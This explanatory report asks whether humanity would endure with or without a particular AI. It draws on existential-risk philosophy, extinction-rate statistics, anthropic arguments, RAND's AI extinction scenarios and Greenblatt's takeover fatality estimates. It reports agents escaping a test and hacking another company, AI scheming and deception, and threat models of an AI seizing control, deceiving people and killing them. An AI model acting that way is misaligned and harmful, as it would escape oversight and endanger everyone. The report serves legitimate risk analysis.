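# Would humanity endure with or without a particular AI? Existential risk, continuity and counterfactuals

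## What does it mean to say that humanity will endure with or without a particular AI?

The continuity claim is that humanity will endure whether or not a particular artificial intelligence (AI) exists. It is one side of a wider argument about whether AI could cause human extinction, which dominated the news in September 2026. CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* recounts that experimental agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had escaped from a test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, then publicly resigned over the danger of extinction. People who reject such warnings often reply with some version of the continuity claim. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), for example, argues bluntly that AI is not about to extinguish humankind and that the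 people in charge of the systems are the ones to worry about.

"Humanity will be fine either way" may be true, but it combines several claims, and evidence for one may not support another. Its meaning depends on which AI the speaker has in mind, what they expect to endure, and whether they mean that survival is likely or that the AI makes no difference to it. People often confuse these last two claims.

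### Which AI?

In the narrowest sense, the claim is about a single model, such as one release of ChatGPT or of Anthropic's Claude. Without that release, almost everything else would remain, including the same company's next release and its rivals' products. A speaker may instead mean one company's whole programme, as in a scenario where OpenAI closes and its competitors carry on. Or the speaker may mean the first superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. Without that one, somebody else's might come first. The speaker may also mean advanced AI as a class, in which case "without" means that nobody builds it.

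Readings of this claim differ in which system, if any, would take the AI's place if its developers never built or released it. A single chatbot may have many substitutes, but advanced AI as a class has none, by definition. We therefore can't infer what a world without advanced AI would be like from the effect of withdrawing one model, or vice versa.

Some apparent contradictions are differences of this kind. The Los Angeles Times commentary is about the systems of 2026, which it says remain under their makers' control, though the makers encouraged the bad behaviour and stopped watching. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the claim that the human species might be gone in about five years. Neither position implies a view about a superintelligence that somebody might build in 2045.

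### What is it that endures?

On the least demanding reading, humanity endures if some people survive and have descendants. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) calls a global disaster "endurable" if humanity could eventually recover from it. His examples are a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade. He adds that endurable does not mean acceptable. Such a disaster would still kill many people and wipe out persecuted groups.

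Bostrom contrasts these disasters with existential risks, which would either wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or do severe and lasting damage to its potential. Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, also bases his account on lost potential. He describes three ways of losing it: humanity could go extinct, civilisation could collapse and never recover, or civilisation could survive in a terrible form that nobody can undo, an unrecoverable dystopia. The species would endure in the last two cases.

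In this report, an existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential for a good future. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe, or a hazard that could cause one. People could also survive, even comfortably, but permanently lose control over their future. This is usually called disempowerment, and whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on what the new holders of power do.

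Choosing a different reading can reverse a person's answer. In *How to Think About the End of the World*, the columnist Soumaya Keynes advises readers to decide what "doom" means to them before they worry about how likely it is. Anyone who cares only about total extinction can take some comfort, she writes, because killing every last human would probably be very hard. But it is also natural to see little difference between extinction and a disaster that kills billions and spares a few billionaires in bunkers. An argument that some humans would survive doesn't address the concern of someone who sees it that way.

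The claim that humanity will endure also needs a time limit, because over a long enough span it is false, with or without AI. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves starts from the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species, and finds that it fails. Humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe. If people lasted as long as physics allows, their end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that bears on a decision, so what matters is premature extinction.

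The meaning of the claim also depends on who counts as part of humanity. Bostrom's wording covers Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include intelligent machines. Ord writes of humanity, but Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes him explaining that he doesn't mean to exclude the value of other animals or of successors to *Homo sapiens*. If AI replaced people and went on to flourish, observers would disagree about whether humanity had endured.

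### The difference an AI makes

Once the AI, the thing that endures and the period are fixed, the question "what difference does this AI make?" has a definite form. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens if somebody builds the AI and what would have happened otherwise. For survival, that gives:

P(humanity endures, given that the AI exists) − P(humanity endures, given that it does not)

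A world without the AI is the actual world with only that AI removed. It still contains the AI's substitutes, as well as nuclear weapons, pandemics and asteroids, so we can't assume it is safe.

Suppose humanity has a 95% chance of enduring with some AI and a 97% chance without it, over a period short enough for the world's population to stay near 8 billion. Suppose also that failing to endure means that everybody dies. Humanity will probably endure either way, so the continuity claim looks sound, but the AI's counterfactual effect is to lower the chance by two percentage points. Expected deaths are 400 million with the AI (5% of 8 billion) and 240 million without it (3%), so the AI adds an expected 160 million deaths.

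The expected figure of 160 million deaths in this example weights the loss by its probability, although in any actual future either everyone dies of extinction or no one does. It is still the right kind of number for comparing this danger with others, and it is enormous. Humanity will most likely survive whether or not we build the AI, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the choice hardly matters, because two high probabilities of survival can differ by an amount that matters a great deal.

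If we swap the two figures, humanity has a 97% chance of enduring with the AI and a 95% chance without it, so the AI prevents an expected 160 million deaths. The continuity claim is as true as before, so we can't infer from it whether the AI helps or harms. To find out, we would have to estimate both probabilities and subtract, which is hard because a gap of two points is much smaller than most people's uncertainty about either one.

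### A case where one AI makes no difference and the danger is extreme

The opposite mistake is to infer from a small counterfactual effect that there is little to fear. The clearest illustration is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals that conflict with ours, and that a superintelligence would easily win the conflict. They conclude that if any company or group anywhere builds one, with anything like current techniques and the present understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

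The book's thesis is conditional. As the Lawfare review points out, the book focuses on what might happen if engineers build a superintelligence, and whether they will is a separate question.

Suppose the thesis is true and two developers are each close to building a superintelligence. If the first builds it, everyone dies. If the first stops and the second is certain to carry on, everyone still dies. Humanity has no chance of enduring in either case, so the first developer's system has no counterfactual effect on whether it endures. The developer's managers could truthfully say that humanity's fate is the same with or without their product, but only because everyone would die either way. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that several causes would each have been enough, so removing any one of them would not change the outcome.

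The benefit of stopping is zero only if the rival is certain to build. If there were a one-in-ten chance that the second developer would never finish, the first could raise humanity's chance of survival from zero to 10% by stopping. By the same arithmetic as before, that is worth 800 million lives in expectation. How often a rival would step in is therefore an important empirical question.

For superintelligence as a class, the same thesis gives the opposite result. If nobody builds one, humanity faces only its other hazards, so the counterfactual effect of the whole class is close to minus 100 percentage points. Yudkowsky and Soares base their practical conclusion on the class as a whole. They stress that machine superintelligence does not exist yet and that its creation can still be prevented, and they wrote the book to rally decision-makers and ordinary people to prevent it. A critic may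 well be right that one company's restraint would achieve nothing, but this does not refute their argument, which is about stopping everyone from building it.

### The main positions, and where they part

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI programme and now invests in AI companies, told CBS News that he sees no plausible path from AI to human extinction. He also said that faster progress lowers the risk, because AI will be among the best defences against threats such as an asteroid. He thinks AI improves humanity's chances, so this is not strictly a continuity claim. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, whose view the Los Angeles Times commentary adopts, regards predictions of extinction as "prophecies" that rest on untestable assumptions. Marcus thinks that AI already does real harm and that constant talk of the end of the world has made things worse. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence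 to be fatal by default. Coxon puts the chance of extinction within ten years above one in ten unless things change. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on AI, says nobody knows, which he sees as a reason to work hard on the bad scenarios now.

Most of these people would agree that extinction would be terrible. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out what they do disagree about by examining what people on each side have argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview series that has hosted many AI researchers and executives. The study covered the podcast from its first episode in April 2018 to episode 493 in March 2026.

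They had two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, read the transcripts and separately summarise each guest's views on the risks of AI. The models broke these views into chains of reasoning, each made of a conclusion and its premises. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and decided on a final one. The models labelled every premise as a definition, a fact, a forecast, a causal belief or a value judgement, and added premises the guest had left unsaid. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, of which 209 concerned existential risk. Of those 209, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

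The models then paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, making 9,182 pairs, and tested whether one person could hold both. In 82% of the pairs, nobody could. For those pairs, the models identified the clashing premises and labelled as "roots" the clashes that did not depend on another clash. Causal beliefs accounted for 40% of the roots but only 29% of the premises, and forecasts for 26% of the roots but only 11% of the premises. Facts accounted for only 19% of the roots, although they made up 39% of the premises. Value judgements accounted for 11% of the roots.

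In one pairing, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. In the models' analysis, their dispute stems from disagreement about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AIs could undo the damage done by rogue ones, and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technology applies to a risk that allows no second chance.

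The method has limits. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains and accepted 196 without reservation, but the chains came from thirty summaries that had already been used in an earlier check, and the students judged only how well the arguments were extracted, not how well the disagreements were sorted by type. Podcast guests are also an unrepresentative sample of informed opinion. Still, Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months and reached the same conclusion, which makes it more credible that the disagreement is mostly about how AI will develop and what it will cause.

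The study's cluster of arguments closest to the continuity claim is about whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor. It contains 20 optimistic chains, grouped into seven causal stories, and 16 pessimistic chains, grouped into six. The guests were talking about AI in general, not a particular model or company. The most common optimistic story, with six chains from five speakers, is that humanity already faces nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, and that advanced AI could neutralise such threats, so it is more likely to save people than to destroy them. The most common pessimistic story, with seven chains from six speakers, is that AI will match or exceed human ability across broad domains, leave people with no necessary role, and take over as the dominant species.

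Two other stories in the cluster are almost identical. In both, machines outlast people over very long periods because machines can hibernate and repair themselves, while human bodies are fragile. The optimists conclude that AI will carry Earth's life and the human legacy to other worlds, and the pessimists conclude that biological intelligence was a brief phase. They expect nearly the same future but disagree about whether it would count as humanity enduring, and no forecast could settle that disagreement.

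Only one of the optimistic stories, told by just two speakers, resembles the continuity claim in its plain form. They say that humanity has repeatedly faced existential challenges and often lived on the verge of destruction, and that these pressures have made it inventive and resilient. Their evidence is the historical record and hardly involves AI.

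## Does humanity's long survival show that it will go on surviving?

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years and has survived ice ages, epidemics and at least one colossal volcanic eruption, for most of that time with nothing more advanced than stone tools. Believers in human resilience cite this record, and it is better evidence than it may sound, because humanity would probably not have lasted this long if the natural risk of extinction had been high.

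Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) worked out that limit in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They based it on how long people have survived, which reflects all natural hazards, including any that nobody has thought of. Adding up the risks of known hazards would leave those out.

### The natural extinction rate

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a constant yearly risk of extinction, m, which is a fair approximation for many groups in the fossil record. The chance of surviving T years is e^(−mT). Humanity would have had about a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years if m were 1 in 87,000, and less than a one-in-a-million chance if m were 1 in 14,000. They conclude that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

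The 10% is the chance that humanity would last this long if the risk were that high. It is not the chance that the risk is that high, which also depends on how plausible high rates seemed before anyone looked at the record.

The record gets longer, and the bound tighter, if we count earlier relatives as human:

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of lasting so long | Yearly risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
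|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 256,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

At its strongest, the argument from humanity's track record is that even the loosest of these bounds implies a better than 99% chance of surviving the next century's natural hazards.

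Other evidence is also consistent with a low rate of natural extinction. The highest fossil-based estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is equivalent to about one extinction per species every 560,000 years. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit Earth about once every 6 million years, and mass extinctions, including the lesser ones, happen about once every 30 million years. Volcanoes are harder to reconcile with this evidence. By one estimate, an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happens about every 17,000 years, so either people can survive most such eruptions or they have been very lucky.

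### Only survivors can look back

Humanity may have survived by luck, which is a real problem for the argument. No species can look back on its own extinction, so anyone who looks back will find an unbroken run of survival, however dangerous the world is. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this observation selection effect makes us underestimate the worst natural risks.

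Ćirković and colleagues give the example of an eruption like that of Toba, an Indonesian volcano, about 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have the eruption, and people would survive on only 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets without an eruption gives 550 that still have people. Only 50 of the 550, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was one in two, so people who judged the risk from these planets' histories would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier the eruption, the larger this factor becomes. The researchers conclude that for events certain to kill everyone, we should have no confidence in estimates based on the historical record.

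Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. In the example, the risk is known and we infer what survivors will see, whereas in reality we know what happened and want to infer the risk. Long survival is evidence that the risk is low, and Thomas argues that this exactly cancels the bias.

The algebra is short. Let p be the chance of an eruption in each period and q the chance of surviving one. The probability of having k eruptions in n periods, and surviving all of them, is:

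[n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × q^k

The selection effect appears only in the last factor, q^k, which does not contain p. The number of eruptions is therefore the same evidence about p as it would be if eruptions were harmless, and the best-supported value of p is the observed frequency, k/n.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history from a safe distance. Unlike Earth's people, she could have discovered that they were extinct, but she has the same evidence about eruptions as they do, and both should reach the same estimate. The argument relies on the disputed premise that people should align their expectations with known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever live. Some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world conflict with this premise. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also defends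 the simple use of historical frequencies, though its author admits there is a high chance that the post misses something.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested their bounds against this problem. They supposed that a species must pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before it can study its own past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bounds loosen by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is, because in a very dangerous world the few species that reach the step must reach it before they go extinct, and therefore early. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000, a typical observer would look back on only about 1,000 years of their species' past.

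Models with several steps, or with a step that becomes more likely over time, give similar results unless early arrival is almost impossible. In the extreme case, the step takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, and humanity's survival record no longer rules out high risks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed delay implausible because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

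Thomas thinks that even the extreme case does not undermine the natural bound. The correction takes it as given that humans became observers at all, but according to Thomas, this fact is strong evidence of a low extinction rate. Once the model includes that evidence, the correction disappears. The natural bound therefore holds exactly if Thomas is right, and roughly if Thomas is wrong but the more plausible of the earlier models are right.

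### Forecasts from age alone

In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott went further and used humanity's age to predict how long it will last. In *A grim reckoning* (1997), he traces the idea to a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. He had no reason to think he had come at a special time, so he estimated a 50% chance that his visit fell in the middle half of the wall's life. If it did, the wall would last for between a third of its age and three times its age, or 2⅔ to 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

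For 95% confidence, Gott uses the middle 95% of a thing's life. If only 2.5% of its life has passed, its future is 39 times as long as its past, and if only 2.5% remains, its future is 1/39 as long. For a species 200,000 years old, this gives between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. The rule also gives a chance of 1/(1 + Y) that something will last for at least another Y times its present age. By this formula, the chance that humanity ends within a century is about 1 in 2,000.

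The physicist Carlton Caves considers Gott's rule badly misused. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves 2000), he imagines coming across a stranger's fiftieth birthday party. The rule gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. Hardly anyone would bet on those odds, because we know how long people live. Caves argues that once we learn a thing's age, we should take what we already believed about how long such things last and rule out the lifespans it has already exceeded, and that the idea that we are not observing at a special time adds nothing.

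Gott reports in *Space Longevity* that the 95% forecast held for 94.55% of the 313 world leaders in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared. This result doesn't answer Caves, who agrees that the rule holds across a large collection of things observed at random moments but objects to using it for one thing whose age we know. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), Caves would allow the rule only where a phenomenon has no identifiable time scales. Gott says the rule is most useful where we have no actuarial data, and he puts humanity in that category. But we know something about the lifespans of other species and about the weapons people have built, and the rule doesn't use that knowledge.

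The related doomsday argument counts people instead of years. As *The Noonday Argument* (2021) explains, it treats your place in the order of human births as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. So early a place would be unlikely if that total were enormous, so the argument favours a short future. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* objects that you were more likely to find yourself in a long-lived species because it contains more people, which restores the original odds. *Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson, 2016) offers a version meant to withstand that objection, and gets a risk of global catastrophe of 0.2% a year, or about 18% a century. Forecasts based only on humanity's age or birth order can thus differ by a factor of several hundred, which is a good reason not to rely on any of them.

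### Recovery after great disasters

Real disasters are better evidence of resilience. The Toba eruption was the most severe of the past two million years, and some researchers believe that it nearly wiped humanity out and left a genetic bottleneck. The evidence for that idea has weakened. *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption* finds only modest cooling in eastern Africa and a drought of less than two years. Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, report that people lived in the region both before and after the eruption. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that people in South Africa thrived throughout, and that most great apes show no bottleneck from that time.

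Some places may have fared much worse. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* describes a gap in the archaeological record of south-eastern Arabia between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, and suggests that Toba could have caused the people there to die out. The date ranges are too broad to prove this, and *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba's last volcanic activity* complicates the question by arguing that the volcano's main active phase included six eruptions over about 10,000 years.

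A later eruption in southern Italy seems to have had similarly uneven effects. According to *The Campanian Ignimbrite Eruption*, people abandoned sites close to the volcano, while one study of sites in the Balkans found no sign of a catastrophic break. In the fourteenth century, the Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people, but the population eventually recovered.

Extinction would take far more than the collapse of states, trade and industry. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A disaster that killed 99% of today's 8 billion people would still leave 80 million, far more than were alive at any time before farming.

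A collapse could still lead to extinction if whatever caused it persisted, or if a second disaster struck the survivors while they were weak. People might also live on without ever rebuilding civilisation, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. We can't judge how likely that is from the historical cases, because past collapses were regional and left other societies nearby. After a global collapse, survivors would have no such neighbours to trade with or learn from.

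### Why new hazards are different

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that their bound applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If we use 81 years in the formula instead of 200,000, a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 35 would still leave a 10% chance of having survived this long. At that rate, extinction would be likely within a lifetime. There are good reasons to think the true risk is much lower, but they come from studying what a nuclear war would do, because 81 years of survival is too short a record to show that the risk is low.

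Nobody has built superintelligence, so T is zero. The chance of having survived is then e^0, or 100%, whatever the risk, so humanity's record of survival is equally likely whether superintelligence is harmless or deadly.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made risks already exceed natural ones. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. On those odds, if one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times the researchers' highest upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes.

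The bound has some use even for natural hazards that people make worse. Anyone who claims that natural diseases now carry a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction must believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have made the risk at least 14 times higher than it was.

Humanity's ability to adapt could help it survive new dangers, as it has helped people live in almost every climate on Earth. But people adapted largely by trial and error, and when one group failed, others survived. This history gives little reassurance about a danger that could strike everyone at once.

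### The other human species

Neanderthals also had a long record of survival. *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* puts their time in Eurasia at about 400,000 years. Shortly before they disappeared, around 40,000 years ago, the formula that gives 1 in 87,000 for us would have given them a bound of about 1 in 174,000 a year. They vanished as *Homo sapiens* was moving into their territory. If the newcomers were the cause, a new kind of hazard, a rival species, ended a record twice as long as ours. This would be the nearest precedent for the fear that AI could displace people.

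The case for competition rests partly on timing and partly on ecology. In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) combined archaeological sites and dates with climate simulations and found that Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* exploited similar niches. Ecologists generally expect that two species can't share a niche in the same environment indefinitely. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* also counts against the idea that climate alone explains the extinction, because Neanderthal numbers fell while the area suitable for them held steady or grew. It finds no good evidence of direct fighting, but the presence of *Homo sapiens* may have kept Neanderthals out of the best areas.

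According to *Living on the edge*, the most commonly accepted explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction is that *Homo sapiens* outcompeted them through better tools, wits or social networks. But some prehistorians doubt that the first *Homo sapiens* in Europe had any such superiority. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón* lists findings that make this superiority harder to believe, including varied Neanderthal diets, complex technology and signs of symbolic behaviour. The El Sidrón family, from Spain, had skeletal abnormalities that point to inbreeding, a sign of a small and isolated population.

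Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, modelled the risks that small populations face from inbreeding, chance swings in births and deaths, and Allee effects (the difficulties sparse populations have in, for example, finding mates). The models suggest that these alone might have been enough to drive the Neanderthals extinct, even if they had been just as capable as modern humans and had never competed with them. *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* likewise names demography as the main factor. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* explores the possibility that modern humans gradually absorbed them through repeated small-scale immigration. Many people today carry some Neanderthal DNA.

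These explanations can be true together. A sparse population might have withstood bad luck for a long time and then died out when newcomers took some of its land. But the more the extinction was due to the population's small size, the less we can learn from it about a species of 8 billion. If competition was decisive, the Neanderthals lost to another human species that needed the same food and land, whereas an AI would have to threaten people in some other way.

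## Could an AI kill everyone?

There are more than 8 billion people, and some live in places almost nobody visits. An AI that set out to kill everyone would have to reach them all. This is the main reason to doubt that any AI could do it, and unlike the argument from humanity's survival record, it applies to new dangers as well as old ones.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe that worry experts. People could use extremely powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. Either path would have to overcome the same obstacle to cause extinction.

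### RAND's three scenarios

In 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a think tank known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to find a way past that obstacle in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Their reasoning, which Vermeer gives in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, was that people are too adaptable, too numerous and too dispersed for AI to wipe them out with any tools it might have. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove the hypothesis.

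They considered only the death of every human being, not the collapse of civilisation or even billions of deaths. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or deliberate damage to the climate, and set aside whether it would want to.

Vermeer writes that some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

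Disease was harder to dismiss. Vermeer thinks that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. If a disease killed 99.99% of 8 billion people, one person in 10,000 would live:

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

That is far more than a few thousand, although the survivors would be thinly spread. A city of a million people would have about 100, and a town of 10,000 would have one. But the calculation assumes everybody catches the disease. If just 1% of people avoided it, another 80 million would survive, many of them in intact communities. Past a certain point, the number of survivors depends much more on how many people avoid the disease than on how deadly it is.

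The RAND team came to a similar view. They thought engineered diseases could probably be far deadlier than natural ones and that AI could help spread them. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction and could not rule it out.

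The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear how AI would help cause it. If people could cause it without AI, the danger is part of the background risk, and the study does not show how much an AI would add to it.

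The RAND study is therefore less reassuring than Vermeer's reputation as a sceptic suggests. It found one scenario that would probably leave survivors, one that it could not settle, and one that could kill everyone but might not need AI. The study also notes that an adversary could combine methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Vermeer concludes that extinction by AI would be very hard to achieve, but that it is not absurd to say it could happen.

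### What an AI would need

The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction in any of these ways:

- the objective of causing it
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover what it is doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

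They think the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, and they conclude that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. However, a person could give the AI the objective, so it would not have to develop it on its own.

The last requirement is especially demanding. Killing most people would almost certainly shut down the infrastructure that today's AI runs on, but the AI would still have to find and kill the survivors. Robots might eventually solve this problem. In a separate paper, RAND warns that a software update could be enough to give hostile AI a physical form in millions of robots, though good security practice could reduce the danger. But to replace human maintainers, robots would have to mine, manufacture, make repairs and maintain one another, as well as move around and carry things.

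The four requirements are probably not independent, since an AI that could run the world's factories without human help would probably also be good at deceiving people. If each requirement had an even chance of being met, all four would be met about 6% of the time if they were independent, but more often if they were linked in this way. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to, and notes that developers have already observed AI with a capacity for scheming and deception.

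### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, thinks RAND analysed the wrong kind of attack. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, it objects that a superintelligence need not limit itself to three methods that human researchers had thought of. It also argues that those who seize power seldom do so by killing everyone in the territory they want, but instead show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless.

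Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The Observatory gives a death toll of 1,150, about 0.01% of the Netherlands' 9 million people, and the country then surrendered. An AI that gained control over humanity in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. It might also gain control with little violence, by manipulating people's beliefs or paying them to do what it needs.

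The example supports the claim that conquest can require far fewer deaths than extermination. It also fits the idea that the worst killing can come after conquest, since the Germans murdered most of the country's Jews during the occupation. But the bombing worked because an invading army was already in the country, and the occupation ended after five years because other armies defeated Germany. An AI would have to gain control everywhere and keep it, with no outside power left to intervene.

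If it managed that, the argument from dispersal would lose most of its force. Suppose that 1,000 isolated communities each have only a 1% chance of surviving some disaster, independently of one another. The chance that every one of them dies out is:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

That is about 1 in 23,000, so humanity would almost certainly survive. Dispersal therefore protects well against a single blow. Suppose instead that an AI with lasting control finds and destroys 10% of the remaining communities each year, and no new ones form. After 66 years, fewer than one would be left on average. The communities are as dispersed as before, but their survival depends on whether the AI keeps looking for them.

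One commenter on the Observatory's article objects that it "moves the goalpost". The commenter says RAND deliberately limited its study to techniques that could cause extinction, and that a critic should offer a concrete strategy the study missed. The reply is that control makes killing easier, as many genocides have shown, and that an AI in control would have no reason to hurry because it could have billions of years to carry out its plans.

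RAND's hypothesis covered every scenario anyone could describe, including a slow extinction after a takeover, so the Observatory is entitled to raise that one. But a slow extinction does not refute RAND's findings about nuclear weapons or disease, and it becomes a conclusive threat only if an AI could gain lasting control of humanity. The Observatory admits that this possibility is speculative and that calculation would do little to settle it. Its objection shifts the question from how an AI could kill everyone to whether it could gain control, which may be more important but is no easier to answer.

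The Observatory's argument requires a loss of control that people can never reverse. Another RAND publication, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), uses "loss of control" for situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. That definition includes incidents that people might end within a day. Evidence that a reversible loss of control can happen is only weak evidence that an irreversible one can.

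### Takeover without extinction

An AI that could kill everyone might still choose not to. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates how many people would die if AIs took over. He defines a takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power while acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions and without being controlled by any other group of people. He guesses that, on average, about half of the people alive at the time would die, and that the chance of human extinction within 300 years would be about 25%.

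These figures assume that a takeover happens. If the probability of a takeover were 10%, Greenblatt's estimates would imply a 2.5% chance of extinction from a takeover and 400 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. There would also be a 7.5% chance that AIs took over and some people survived.

Greenblatt considers three reasons why AIs might kill people. Doing so could make a takeover easier or help the AIs keep power afterwards. People could also die as a side effect of industrial growth, if the AIs expanded their factories and energy use until Earth was no longer habitable. Or the AIs might actively want to harm people, perhaps because of something they picked up in training, though he considers this unlikely.

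Most of the extinction risk in Greenblatt's estimate comes from industrial growth, which would kill people because they were in the way. The RAND team, by contrast, thought that nobody would cause extinction without intending to. The two conclusions are compatible because RAND considered attacks on a world that people still ran, whereas Greenblatt considered what powerful AIs might do once nobody could stop them.

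Greenblatt argues that people might survive because keeping them alive would take very few of an AI's resources. AIs could put everyone in shelters while they expanded, which he thinks would probably delay them by less than a month. If they planned to use the resources of many galaxies, they would lose well under a billionth of the total through the delay. Even a slight concern for people might therefore be enough for AIs to spare them. AIs without any such concern might still spare people in return for a reward from someone else. He suggests that the reward could come from aliens the AIs might meet one day, or through "acausal trade", a speculative form of cooperation between parties who cannot communicate but can predict what each other would do.

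Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85%, and the chance that a small motive would not be enough at 20%. It might fail, for example, if rival AIs were racing one another and none could afford to slow down. This leaves about a 70% chance that the motive would exist and be sufficient (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). He then makes some allowance for stronger motives and for AIs that do not want rapid growth. His estimates for each cause of death are:

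| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| A desire to harm people | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
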